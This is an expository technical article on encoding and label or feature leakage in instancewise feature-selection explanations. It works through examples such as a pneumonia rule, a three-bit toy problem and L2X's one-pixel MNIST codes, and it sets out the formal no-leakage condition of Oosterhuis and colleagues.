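# Formal definitions of encoding in feature-selection explanations

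## How choosing features can give away a prediction

A feature-selection explanation is a subset of the inputs to a prediction, shown to a person as the inputs that mattered. It might be a patch of pixels from a photograph or a few words from a film review. Older feature-selection methods produce one list of useful variables for a whole data set, but the explanations treated here vary from case to case. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach as "instancewise feature selection" in *Learning to Explain*. They trained one model to pick, for any given input, the features most informative about the prediction.

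Researchers often score such an explanation by how well it predicts the label, such as a diagnosis. This is a problem because the choice of features can predict the label by itself.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, illustrate this with the task of telling bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. A rule uses the patient's whole record to calculate the probability of pneumonia. If the probability is high, the rule shows the patient's height as the explanation. Otherwise it shows the patient's hair colour. Neither feature has any physiological bearing on pneumonia, yet anyone who knows the rule can diagnose the patient from which feature is shown, without reading its value. If the rule switches at a probability of one half, guessing pneumonia whenever height appears and a cold otherwise is exactly as accurate as the best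 guess from the full record, because the two guesses are always the same.

A doctor who trusted the explanation would conclude that height is a sign of pneumonia and would not see the symptoms and lab results behind the prediction. This is called encoding, which means that the selection of features carries information about the label that the values shown do not. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports a trained system that classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. *Hide&amp;Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) still counts encoding among the main obstacles for methods of this kind.

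A selection can vary from patient to patient without encoding anything. Suppose the rule showed height when a coin landed heads and hair colour when it landed tails. The selection would vary, but it would not help with diagnosis. Informally, encoding occurs when the choice of features depends on something that is informative about the label but is not shown.

### The explanation as a pair

A selector is the rule or model that takes the whole input x and decides which features to show. Its output, e(x), is the selection or mask: a string with a one for each feature shown and a zero for each feature hidden. The selected values are the values of the features that have a one. If the input is [a, b, c] and the selection is [0, 1, 1], the selected values are [b, c], and the explanation is the pair of the two:

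([0, 1, 1], [b, c])

Puli and colleagues treat the selector as a fixed function of the input. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, also let the selector draw the mask at random, with probabilities that depend on the input.

Discarding the mask and keeping only the values is not a workable way to stop encoding, because the values can't be interpreted without knowing which features they belong to. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy person, whereas a temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal, and the number 110 alone could be either. An explanation therefore has to identify the features it shows, so the selector can always convey information through its choice of features as well as through their values.

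Many papers instead write the explanation as a full-length input in which a special symbol replaces every hidden feature. This form is equivalent to the pair as long as the symbol cannot be mistaken for a feature value. Oosterhuis and colleagues use an empty-set sign to distinguish a hidden feature from one that equals zero, and they point out that anyone can then recover the mask exactly from the masked input. Other methods, including that of Chen, Song and colleagues, replace hidden features with zeros. If a feature can itself be zero, the two forms are no longer equivalent, because a zero could be either a real value or a hidden feature.

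Now take some particular selection v and some particular list of values u, and write x_v for the values that the features in v have in the input x. Two descriptions turn out to pick out the same inputs. If the explanation is (v, u), then the selector chose v, and the features in v have the values u; both facts can be read directly off the pair. Conversely, if the selector chose v, then the values in the explanation are by construction those of the features in v, and if these equal u, the explanation is (v, u). In symbols:

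{x : the explanation of x is (v, u)} = {x : e(x) = v} ∩ {x : x_v = u}

Since the events are the same, so are the probabilities of the label y given either one:

P(y | explanation is (v, u)) = P(y | x_v = u and e(x) = v)

For discrete inputs, the second line follows directly from the first. For continuous inputs, each exact value has probability zero, so Puli and colleagues use a measure-theoretic argument to show that the same equality holds for almost every u.

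The feature values alone give P(y | x_v = u), an average over every input in which the features in v have the values u, including inputs for which the selector would have selected other features. The explanation adds a second condition, that the selector selected v, and this condition is the source of the problem. In the pneumonia case, the probability of pneumonia given a height of 180 cm is close to the overall rate among the patients, but it is high when we also condition on the rule having selected height.

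### Three bits and a label

The pneumonia rule is an extreme case because it shows only irrelevant features. Puli and colleagues also give a small example in which the selector shows relevant features and the problem remains. It has three independent fair bits, a, b and c, and a binary label y. When c is 1, y equals a with probability 0.9 and is the opposite of a otherwise. When c is 0, y depends on b in the same way.

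The bit c is what Jethani and colleagues call a control-flow feature, and some other papers call a "switch feature": it decides which other features determine the label. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients who arrive with chest pain. An abnormal level indicates that cardiac imaging is the right basis for predicting whether the patient will die. If the level is normal, the cause of the pain may lie outside the heart, and a chest X-ray might be more informative. In an example from Ellinson and colleagues, a café's profit depends on its sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on its sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea above that, so the temperature matters every day.

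The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. This explanation seems sensible at first because the selector always shows the bit that the label depends on. The table lists all eight inputs, each with probability 1/8.

| a | b | c | Probability that y = 1 | Selection | Selected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | [0, 1, 0] | b = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | [1, 0, 0] | a = 0 |
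| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | [0, 1, 0] | b = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | [1, 0, 0] | a = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | [0, 1, 0] | b = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | [1, 0, 0] | a = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | [0, 1, 0] | b = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | [1, 0, 0] | a = 1 |

Suppose first that someone learns only that a is 1. That leaves the last four rows, all equally likely, and the label is 1 with probability

P(y = 1 | a = 1) = (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.7

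Now suppose the person learns that a is 1 from the explanation. The selector shows a only when c is 1, so just two of the four rows survive, and

P(y = 1 | a = 1 and the selector showed a) = (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.9

In the two excluded rows, where a is 1 but the selector showed b, the probability is (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.5. The 0.7 is the average of 0.9, from the cases where a matters, and 0.5, from the cases where it does not. When a = 0, the same calculation gives 0.3 given the value alone and 0.1 given the explanation. The numbers for b are the same by symmetry.

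The table also shows the event identity. Four rows have a = 1, and four have the selection [1, 0, 0]. The two rows that have both are exactly those whose explanation is ([1, 0, 0], 1).

The displayed value justifies 70% confidence, while the explanation justifies 90%. The difference comes entirely from c, which the user never sees. If the selector showed c alongside the relevant bit, the gap would disappear, because a = 1 and c = 1 together give a probability of 0.9 and the choice between a and b would add no further information.

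Puli and colleagues use a version without noise, in which the label always equals the relevant bit, to show how confusing the hidden c can be. In both the third and fourth rows, a is 0 and b is 1, but the label and the displayed value are both 1 in the third row and both 0 in the fourth. Someone who saw only the explanations would find that the displayed bit always matched the label, but couldn't tell why it was sometimes a and sometimes b.

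### Independence, entropy and mutual information

Attempts to define encoding rely on a few standard terms from probability and information theory, and the three bits supply a number for each.

Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not change the probabilities of the other. When c is 1, the label y depends on a alone and is independent of b: P(y = 1 | c = 1) and P(y = 1 | c = 1 and b = 1) are both 0.5.

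Conditioning can also create a dependence. The label y is 1 half the time whatever c is. But given a = 1, the probability that y is 1 is 0.9 if c is 1 and 0.5 if c is 0. Anyone who tested the features one at a time would therefore discard c as uninformative, although it determines which of the other two bits affects the label.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity y it is

H(y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

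where the sum runs over the possible values of y. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The label in the example is 1 half the time, like a fair coin, so its entropy is ln 2, about 0.693 nats. Knowing a moves the odds to 70:30 one way or the other and lowers the entropy to about 0.611 nats. Even knowledge of all three bits leaves about 0.325 nats, because of the 10% noise.

The mutual information of two quantities is the average amount by which knowing one reduces the entropy of the other. For a and y it is 0.693 − 0.611, or about 0.082 nats. Mutual information is the same in both directions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two quantities are independent, a standard result stated as a proposition in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021). For c and y it is zero, which is consistent with the coin-flip odds above. Entropy and mutual information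 have conditional versions, which apply the same formulas to the probabilities under a given condition. Conditional mutual information is zero exactly when the two quantities are conditionally independent, so it can measure the size of a dependence that a yes-or-no test would only detect.

### Explaining data and explaining a model

The label can be the true outcome, such as whether the patient really has pneumonia, or the output of a trained model, depending on whether the explanation is about the data or the model. Puli and colleagues observe that the literature often mixes the two. They distinguish the two cases by the choice of joint distribution over inputs and labels. To explain the data, one samples inputs and their labels from the population. To explain a model, one samples only the inputs from the population and draws each label from the model's predicted probabilities for that input.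 The calculations above use only the joint distribution, so they apply in both cases. Jethani and colleagues also leave the choice open, while Chen, Song and colleagues use only the model's output.

Whether the label comes from the data or from a model can change whether a selector encodes, though. Suppose a crude model of the three-bit data ignores b and c and always outputs a. The selector is the same as before, but the label is now the model's output. When the selector shows a = 1, the label is certain to be 1, as it would be given the value a = 1 alone. When it shows b = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.5, the same as for b = 1 when the selection is unknown. The earlier gap between 0.7 and 0.9 is gone, so the selector does not encode when it explains this model, although it does when it explains the data.

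Which distribution to use depends on what the user wants to know. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) made this argument about Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, since that model made the decision. A biologist looking for the genes behind a leukaemia drug's effect cares about the disease, not about any particular model. The paper compared a version of the method that breaks the correlations between known and unknown features with one that preserves them. On real loan data, changing the features that the first version ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the second ranked highest. On gene data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the 1,000 genes,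 the second version found more of those 40. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes a well-known tension between explaining the model and explaining the data.

The split between those two versions does not exactly match the one that Puli and colleagues draw. Their method for explaining a model replaces the label but keeps the correlations among the inputs, and these correlations can make a feature informative about a model that never receives it. For example, Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The version of Shapley values that respects correlations still gave body mass index some of the credit. A selector that always showed body mass index would not encode, because a constant selection carries no information. The value it showed would help to predict the model's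 output, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the model uses body mass index.

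## Selectors trained together with their predictor: encoding observed before it was defined

The height-and-hair-colour rule was designed to encode, but researchers first found encoding in systems where it was unintended. In those systems, one model learned to select features while another learned to predict the label from them.

Such systems are appealing because they are fast. For every prediction they explain, many explanation methods rerun the model with numerous combinations of features hidden. A trained selector needs heavy computation only during training and can then explain any new input in a single pass. The usual way to judge its selections during training is to measure how well a predictor can recover the label from the features shown.

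The model being explained is a poor choice for this predictor. Jethani and colleagues point out that a model trained on complete inputs has never processed one with most of its features masked, so its output on such an input may mean little. Chen and colleagues' L2X and INVASE, a similar method from 2019, therefore train a new predictor on masked inputs at the same time as the selector.

### Joint training

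The selector and the predictor share one objective. Training adjusts both models to make the following average, taken over the training data, as large as possible:

average of [ ln q(y | masked x) − λ R(s) ]

Here s is the mask the selector produced for input x, and q(y | masked x) is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label. R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of features shown, and λ sets its weight. INVASE makes a separate random yes-or-no choice for each feature and uses the number of features shown as the penalty. L2X has no penalty term but limits the number of features to a k chosen in advance.

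The predictor trains only on inputs that its own selector has masked. If it learns perfectly, it outputs P(y | x_v = u and e(x) = v), the probability of the label given the whole explanation, rather than P(y | x_v = u), the probability given the values alone. In the three-bit example, it would output 0.9 when the selector shows a = 1, although the probability given that value alone is 0.7. The objective does not distinguish between information from the values and information from the mask, so a selector can raise the score by choosing masks that are informative in themselves.

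The selector and predictor can develop a code through joint training alone. Suppose that early in training the selector happens to select one pixel more often for threes and another more often for eights. The predictor learns this association, and from then on the selector scores better if it selects each pixel more consistently for its digit.

### One pixel per digit

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained each method on 60,000 images with several limits or penalties on the number of pixels, and kept the version that used the fewest pixels while staying within five percentage points of the accuracy of a model that saw the whole image (97.8%). L2X needed only one pixel for its selector and predictor to classify 96.0% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

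No single pixel's value could reveal a digit that reliably. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same selections to a separate predictor trained on randomly masked images (the basis of their EVAL-X score), accuracy fell to 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. For INVASE it fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. The drop also appeared on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. On these images, L2X's own predictor was right 75.0% of the time and the separate one 54.0%.

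A short calculation shows how one pixel can be enough. A selector that shows exactly one of 784 pixels has 784 possible masks, and a choice among 784 options can carry up to

log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits

of information, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The selector can classify the image itself and then pass the answer on through the position of the pixel, so the limit on accuracy is how well the selector recognises digits. With two pixels, there are 306,936 possible masks, worth about 18.2 bits.

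The 9.6 bits figure assumes that the predictor can always tell which pixel the selector chose. L2X replaces hidden pixels with zeros, so a code has to use nonzero pixels. This leaves fewer positions to choose from in any given image, but the code needs only ten distinguishable signals.

### Earlier reports from text

Researchers working on text had described the same problem before the digit result. Their selectors pick a few words, called a rationale, from a document, and a predictor classifies the document from those words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls it "degeneration" when rationales signal the label through trivial choices. For example, the selector might pick a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones, or the first word for one class and the last word for the other.

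The paper attributes this to cooperation, since the code helps both models and their training ignores the words left out. Its remedy is to train a third model to predict the label from the unselected words, and to train the selector to make that model fail. This works against the punctuation code, because that code leaves out all the words that indicate the label. It would not detect the three-bit selector from the previous section. When that selector shows the relevant bit, it hides c and the irrelevant bit, and given those two the label is still 50:50.

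Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, trained an explainer to send a few words to a simple classifier, which they called the layperson. To keep the pair from using a trivial code, they barred the explainer from sending very common words such as "the" and hid the original classifier's prediction from it for most of its training. These measures make a code harder to form, but the pair can still form one with the remaining words.

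### What the objective rewards

Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective favours codes like the one on the digits, so such a code need not be an accident of training.

Their Lemma 1 covers labels without noise, where the input fully determines the label. If there are also no more classes than features, and the penalty rises with each additional feature, then a selector that achieves the best possible score shows at most one feature for any input.

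The proof constructs a code that assigns a different feature to each class. The selector classifies the input and shows only the feature assigned to that class. The predictor recovers the class from the feature's position and is always right, so the first term of the objective reaches its maximum of zero. Showing more features cannot improve the predictions and increases the penalty. The predictor doesn't use the feature's value, and one class needs no feature because an empty mask can identify it. In the experiments, a jointly trained comparison model called BASE-X did something close to this, marking some ones and sevens with very few pixels or none.

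The result extends to uncertain labels, with each mask serving as an index to a list of probabilities. For D features, the number of masks that show at most j of them is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, j)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. If the label's probabilities take no more distinct settings than this, a selector and predictor exist that convey the right setting every time while showing at most j features. With 784 pixels and j = 1 there are 785 masks, enough to convey the probability of a yes-or-no label to within a tenth of a percentage point.

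Lemma 2 concerns control-flow features, which decide which branch of a decision tree to follow. It assumes that the label comes from such a tree, and that each branch ends in a different set of features that determine the label's probability. A jointly trained selector can give the predictor only the set at the end of the branch. Because each set is different, the predictor can infer the branch from the mask. Omitting the control-flow features therefore doesn't make its predictions worse, and the penalty favors omitting them.

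In the troponin example, the selector would show cardiac imaging for one patient and a chest X-ray for another, but never the troponin blood test that determined which image it showed. The predictor would still be accurate, because the choice of image reveals whether troponin was abnormal. The doctor would see which image mattered but have no way to find out why.

In the three-bit example, knowing the whole input still leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty about the label, so the first term of the objective cannot exceed −0.325. A selector that shows both c and the relevant bit reaches this limit with two features and scores −0.325 − 2λ. A selector that shows only the relevant bit also reaches the limit, because the mask reveals c, but it uses one feature and scores −0.325 − λ. Lemma 2 is based on this comparison.

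A pure code scores higher still. The selector shows a when the label is likely to be 1 and shows nothing when it is likely to be 0. The predictor ignores the value of a and uses only whether it is shown. This pair also reaches −0.325 and shows half a feature on average, so it scores −0.325 − 0.5λ. Using b or c as the marker would work equally well. The proof of Lemma 2 therefore establishes less than its wording suggests. It shows that leaving out control-flow features scores higher than including them alongside the rest, but the best-scoring selector may still show one of them as an arbitrary signal.

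Trained systems did not follow the lemma exactly either. Jethani and colleagues tested them on three synthetic data sets with eleven independent, normally distributed features, in which the sign of the eleventh decides which group of the others determines the label. According to the lemma, a jointly trained selector should never show the eleventh feature. L2X showed it in 24%, 31% and 62% of cases in the three sets, and INVASE in 41%, 47% and 38%. Jethani and colleagues attribute the INVASE results to incomplete optimisation of its objective. They attribute the L2X results to the lack of a penalty for extra features below its limit, which allowed it to include the eleventh when there was room.

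### Why this does not define encoding

These results describe the optimum of a particular training objective, and they require a predictor that learns alongside the selector. The height-and-hair-colour rule encodes even though nobody trained it and it has no such predictor. The lemmas cannot be used to decide whether an arbitrary selector, such as a doctor's rule of thumb or a program from an unknown source, encodes.

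The outcomes that the lemmas describe can't serve as a test either. Lemma 1 ends with a selector that shows at most one feature. But if the label copies one feature, a selector that always shows that feature also meets this description, and it hides nothing. Lemma 2 ends with a selector that leaves out the control-flow feature. In the three-bit example, a selector that always shows feature a also leaves out the control-flow feature, c, but its selection carries no information because it never varies.

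The drop in accuracy under a separate predictor is better evidence, and a fall from 96.0% to 11.4% is hard to explain in any other way. A small drop is ambiguous, because the separate predictor must make predictions from every possible subset of features and may just be less accurate. On the synthetic data, Jethani and colleagues compared the separate predictor with 2,048 models, one for each subset, and found that it slightly underestimated the value of the selections.

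Puli and colleagues later wrote that earlier work made the right observations about the extra predictive power of an explanation but did not formalise it. Oosterhuis and colleagues also knew of no formal definition before their own.

### Zero as a signal

The argument about training has continued to develop. Ellinson and colleagues start from the loss that a feature-selection method is meant to minimise, which compares the label's probabilities given the full input with those given the selected values:

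average of [ KL( P(y | x) ‖ P(y | selected values) ) + λ × number of features selected ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. This loss is hard to compute because the set of selected values changes from input to input, while a neural network expects an input of fixed length. Methods such as INVASE therefore fill the gaps with a fixed value, usually zero, and replace the second distribution with the predictor's output for the filled-in vector. The change matters because the predictor's input now includes the positions of the zeros.

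A zero works well as a signal that the selector hid a feature, even when the feature itself can be zero. A continuous feature, such as an exact temperature, has probability zero of equaling any particular number, so a zero in its place almost certainly comes from the selector.

The theorem in their appendix applies to a feature whose values fall into separate ranges, where only the range matters to the label once the other features are known. In the café example, it matters whether the temperature is above or below 20°C, but not by how much. Under this condition, the selector that minimises the loss with filled-in values differs from the one that minimises the intended loss.

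The proof starts with the best selector and predictor under the intended loss. With a small enough λ, this selector always shows the temperature. Now change two things:

1. The selector hides the temperature on warm days and otherwise works as before.
2. The predictor treats a missing temperature as a sign that the day was warm and otherwise works as before.

The predictions stay the same, because the predictor needed only the range. But on warm days the selector shows one fewer feature, so the average loss falls by λ times the probability of a warm day. The intended solution therefore cannot minimize the training loss.

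This covers cases that the earlier lemmas do not. The label can be a number instead of a class, and a classification task can have more classes than features. The feature need not determine which other features the label depends on. In another of their examples, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The branches of a decision tree can also use the same features. If a label depended on the sum of two quantities in winter and on their difference in summer, the set of features shown would not reveal the season and Lemma 2 would not apply, but a selector could still signal summer by hiding the date.

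The same change raises the score in the three-bit example. If the selector hides c whenever c is 1, it shows 1.5 features on average instead of two, and the predictor is as accurate as before. The construction works here even though the theorem does not cover this case. The theorem requires the feature to matter whatever the values of the others, and c makes no difference when a and b are equal.

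### The missing half

The proof works for whichever range the selector hides, including the most probable one. As a corollary, some selector–predictor pair beats the intended pair and misses the feature with exactly that range's probability.

Ellinson and colleagues tested this on synthetic data like that in the 2021 experiments, with a normally distributed eleventh feature whose sign determines which other features matter. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the corollary guarantees that there is a selector-predictor pair that misses the eleventh feature in 50% of cases. Over 20 runs on each of three data sets, INVASE identified the feature as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. Their own method, Hide&Seek, identified it in a median of 100% of cases, as did REAL-X, which trains its predictor separately.

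The corollary does not predict the 51% figure. Ellinson and colleagues stress that it shows only that a code exists, that training may fail to find this code, and that other codes may miss the feature more often. In this benchmark the branches use different features, so Lemma 2 already provides a way to leave out the eleventh feature every time. The rate was also unstable, with INVASE identifying the feature between 6% and 84% of the time when they repeated the test at nine levels of correlation between features.

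There is better evidence that INVASE's problem was specific to the eleventh feature, which its mask could replace. INVASE found 90%, 83% and 90% of the important features on the three data sets. When Ellinson and colleagues added the eleventh feature by hand wherever INVASE had missed it, those figures rose to at least 99.8%, so INVASE had missed almost no other important features.

The L2X figure is harder to interpret. L2X had to show five of the eleven features, and a random choice of five would include any given one 45% of the time. L2X also found only about half of the important features overall, so its 58% may be due more to poor selection than to a code. LIME, an older method that explains a separately trained model by fitting a simple linear one around each input, identified the eleventh feature in only 18% of cases when the features were uncorrelated. LIME has no jointly trained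 predictor to receive a code, so missing a control-flow feature does not prove encoding.

### Random values in place of zeros

Hide&Seek still trains the selector and predictor together, but it replaces each hidden feature with a value drawn at random from that feature's own distribution, in practice the value from another row of the training data. For example, a hidden temperature is replaced with the temperature on another day. The predictor therefore receives a complete, ordinary-looking input that doesn't directly show which features were hidden.

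The table shows the effect on the selectors from the three-bit example. Each score is the average log-probability that the best possible predictor assigns to the correct label, before any penalty for the number of features. A predictor with no information about the label scores −0.693.

| Selector | Features shown on average | Hidden bits replaced by a fixed symbol | Hidden bits replaced by random bits |
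|---|---|---|---|
| c and the relevant bit | 2 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| The same, but without c when c = 1 | 1.5 | −0.325 | −0.450 |
| The relevant bit only | 1 | −0.325 | −0.509 |
| a when y = 1 is likely, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | −0.325 | −0.672 |

With a fixed symbol, all four selectors allow equally good predictions, so the penalty gives the best score to the one that shows the least. With random bits, hiding c makes predictions worse. If the predictor receives a = 1 and b = 0, either bit could be the real one, and the best possible prediction is 50:50. For any λ below about 0.18, the selector that shows c and the relevant bit now has the best score of the four.

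In practice, the method mixes each feature's real value with a random one in proportions set by the selector, so that ordinary gradient-based training can adjust the selector and predictor together. Afterwards, it counts a feature as selected if the real value's share exceeds one half. The predictor may therefore have received part of the real value of a feature that counts as hidden. The theoretical argument against leaks covers only the version in which each feature is either fully shown or fully hidden.

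That argument also requires the replacements to be drawn from the conditional distribution, meaning the distribution of the hidden features given the values shown. A replacement drawn from the feature's overall distribution can clash with the other values. A temperature of 2°C on a day of heavy iced-tea sales would suggest that the temperature is a replacement, and the predictor could then infer that the selector had hidden it. With conditional draws, for a fixed set of hidden features, the completed input has exactly the same distribution as a real one, so no predictor can tell them apart. Draws from the overall distribution have this property only if the hidden features are independent of each other and of those shown.

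Hide&Seek uses the simpler draws because conditional distributions are hard to learn. To exploit these draws, a predictor would first have to learn which combinations of values are implausible. This did not happen in the tests, where Hide&Seek identified the eleventh feature in 99.4% of cases even with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of features. This is good evidence for data of that kind, but not a guarantee.

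Ellinson and colleagues' argument for the guarantee on conditional draws also has a gap. It assumes that the set of hidden features is fixed, but a selector's choice depends on the input. They acknowledge this problem for knockoffs, another source of replacements they test. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, built so that swapping any fixed set of originals for their copies leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Ellinson and colleagues note that this no longer holds when the set depends on the data.

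Adding a fourth fair bit, r, to the three-bit example shows that the gap matters. This bit is independent of the label and the other bits. The selector computes the more likely label from a, b and c, shows r if it equals that label, and otherwise shows nothing. Random fair bits replace everything hidden, as the conditional distribution requires here.

Half the time r matches the likely label and reaches the predictor unchanged. In the other half a random bit takes its place, and this matches half the time. The predictor therefore receives a bit that equals the likely label with probability 0.75. Since the likely label is correct 90% of the time, the bit equals the true label with probability

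0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

This is as informative as always showing a, although r is pure noise and appears only half the time. Training would be unlikely to find this code, because at every λ either showing c with the relevant bit or showing nothing scores better. But the code is a leak under conditional draws, because the decision to show r depends on a, b and c, which the selector never shows. Oosterhuis and colleagues centred their formal account on that kind of dependence.

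## Label leakage and feature leakage: the definitions of Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand

Oosterhuis and colleagues presented their definitions at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2024. The definitions do not involve a jointly trained predictor, so they apply to any selector, including a handwritten rule. They distinguish label leakage, in which the selection reveals information about the label, from feature leakage, in which it reveals information about the values of the hidden features.

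### The two definitions

With v, x_v and u as before, write x_w for the values of the features that the selection v hides.

A selector has no label leakage if, for someone who already knows the selected values, learning that the selector chose those features leaves the probability of every label unchanged:

P(y | x_v = u) = P(y | x_v = u and e(x) = v)

It has no feature leakage if learning this also leaves the probabilities of the hidden values unchanged:

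P(x_w | x_v = u) = P(x_w | x_v = u and e(x) = v)

Each equation must hold for every explanation the selector can produce. A single exception, however rare, counts as a leak, and the definitions do not measure the leak's size. Oosterhuis and colleagues say a selector has "leakage" if it has either kind.

The three-bit selector, which shows only the relevant bit, has both kinds of leakage. When a = 1, knowing that the selector showed a raises the probability that the label is 1 from 0.7 to 0.9, which is label leakage. It also raises the probability that the hidden bit c is 1 from 0.5 to 1, which is feature leakage.

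Label leakage matches the informal idea of encoding and is equivalent to the conditional-dependence definition that Puli and colleagues published four months later. Feature leakage includes more cases. For example, a selector for the three bits might show c when c is 0 and nothing when c is 1. This selector has feature leakage, because an empty explanation reveals that c is 1. It has no label leakage, because c alone does not help predict the label.

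Oosterhuis and colleagues give two reasons for ruling out feature leakage as well. First, a feature has not really been left out if its value can be inferred from the mask. Second, they argue that feature leakage implies label leakage when features and labels are correlated. The example with c shows that this implication can fail, even though the label depends on c in combination with the other bits. It fails when the leaked value adds no information about the label beyond the values of the selected features. The first reason still holds because it does not depend on this implication.

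### The sum of two bits

Their own example has two independent fair bits and a label equal to the sum of the bits, so the label is 0, 1 or 2. Each row of the table has probability 1/4.

| First bit | Second bit | Label | Selection | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | [1, 0] | first bit = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | [0, 1] | second bit = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] | second bit = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] | nothing |

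The four explanations are all different, so someone who knows the selector's rule can recover both bits and the label from any of them, even though the selector shows only three of the eight values in the table.

The mask alone determines the label, which is 2 for [1, 0], 1 for [0, 1] and 0 for [0, 0]. The user needs the displayed value only when the label is 1, to see which of the two bits is 1.

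If the first bit is 1, that value alone justifies only that the label is 1 or 2 with equal probability, but the explanation makes 2 certain. In the last row, the user sees no values, so the labels 0, 1 and 2 should keep their original probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. But the empty mask makes 0 certain, so an explanation that shows no values can leak as much as one that shows some.

Without leakage, perfect prediction requires both bits, since either bit alone always leaves two labels equally likely.

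### The condition for no leakage

The main result is that a selector has neither kind of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it selects. In symbols, for every selection the selector can make,

P(e(x) = v | x_v = u) = P(e(x) = v | x_v = u, x_w, y)

The proof takes a few lines. Hold the selected values fixed at x_v = u throughout, and write "v" for the event that the selector chose v. The probability that the label is y and the selector chose v can be split in two ways:

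P(y | v) × P(v) = P(v | y) × P(y)

Dividing both sides by P(v) × P(y) gives

P(y | v) / P(y) = P(v | y) / P(v)

If there is no label leakage, the left side is 1 for every label. The right side must then also be 1, so the probability of the selection does not depend on the label. The argument also works in reverse. Replacing y with the hidden values x_w gives the same result for feature leakage. The proof assumes only that the choice of selector does not alter the data.

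The condition concerns the label and the hidden values together, and in general a mask could be independent of each but still depend on the combination. For example, a selector that received the label could choose its mask according to whether the label matched a hidden bit. This can't happen in the setting of Oosterhuis and colleagues, because the selector receives only the features, so the label has no further effect on the mask once all the features are known. For the same reason, a selector with no feature leakage cannot have label leakage either.

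The condition can be tested in practice by comparing pairs of inputs. If two inputs have the same values for the features in v, the selector must choose v with the same probability for both. One pair that fails is enough to prove a leak, but proving that there is no leak requires showing that no pair fails.

The test is simpler for a deterministic selector. If it shows certain values for one input, it must show exactly those features for every input that contains those values. In the three-bit example, the selector leaks because it shows a for [1, 0, 1] but b for [1, 0, 0], although both inputs contain a = 1. The alternative that shows c along with the relevant bit passes, because every input with a = 1 and c = 1 gets the same explanation.

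An obvious way to build a random selector fails this test. It scores each possible selection using only the values that selection would show, then divides each score by the total to get a probability. Oosterhuis and colleagues point out that the total depends on the hidden features too. Suppose a selector shows one of two fair bits, with a score of 2 for a bit that is 1 and a score of 1 for a bit that is 0. If the first bit is 1, the selector shows it with probability 2/3 when the second bit is 0 but only 1/2 when the second bit is 1. A user who sees that the first bit is 1 can then infer that the probability of the second being 0 is 4/7.

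### Why a single feature requires a blind choice

Under this condition, a selector that must show exactly one feature cannot take the input into account if every combination of feature values is possible. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this restriction unintuitive but apparently unavoidable.

Two bits, a and b, are enough to show why. By the condition, the probability of showing a can depend only on a, so call it f(a). Likewise, call the probability of showing b g(b). The selector always shows one of the two, so for every input

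f(a) + g(b) = 1

When b is 0, a can be either 0 or 1, so f(0) + g(0) = 1 and f(1) + g(0) = 1, which means that f(0) = f(1). The same argument with a held fixed shows that g(0) = g(1). The only leak-free selectors are therefore those that always show a, always show b, or toss a coin whose odds are the same for every input.

The same argument applies with more features. If one feature changes while the rest stay fixed, the probability of showing that feature cannot change. Letting the selector sometimes show nothing does not help, because an empty selection contains no values, so its probability must be the same for every input.

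In the café example, if all combinations of temperature and sales were possible, a leak-free explanation with one feature could show the temperature every day or coffee sales every day, but it couldn't switch between them depending on the weather. A leak-free explanation needs at least two features to adapt to the input, because one has to justify the choice of the other.

The assumption about combinations is essential. Oosterhuis and colleagues give an example with three features. In every input, exactly one of them is 1 and the other two are 0. A selector that shows whichever feature is 1 depends on the input but has no leakage. Anyone who sees that the first feature is 1 knows that the others are 0, so the selection adds no further information.

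### The best selector when everything is known

If the joint distribution of features and labels is fully known, the condition turns the search for the best leak-free selector into a linear program, which computers can solve routinely. The unknowns are the probabilities of the selections. Two inputs that look the same under a mask must share one probability, so there is one unknown for each possible masked input. Three bits give 27 unknowns, because each bit can be 0, 1 or hidden. Eight equations, one for each full input, require the probabilities of that input's possible selections to add up to 1. Solving the program gives the probabilities that minimise the prediction error plus the penalty for features shown.

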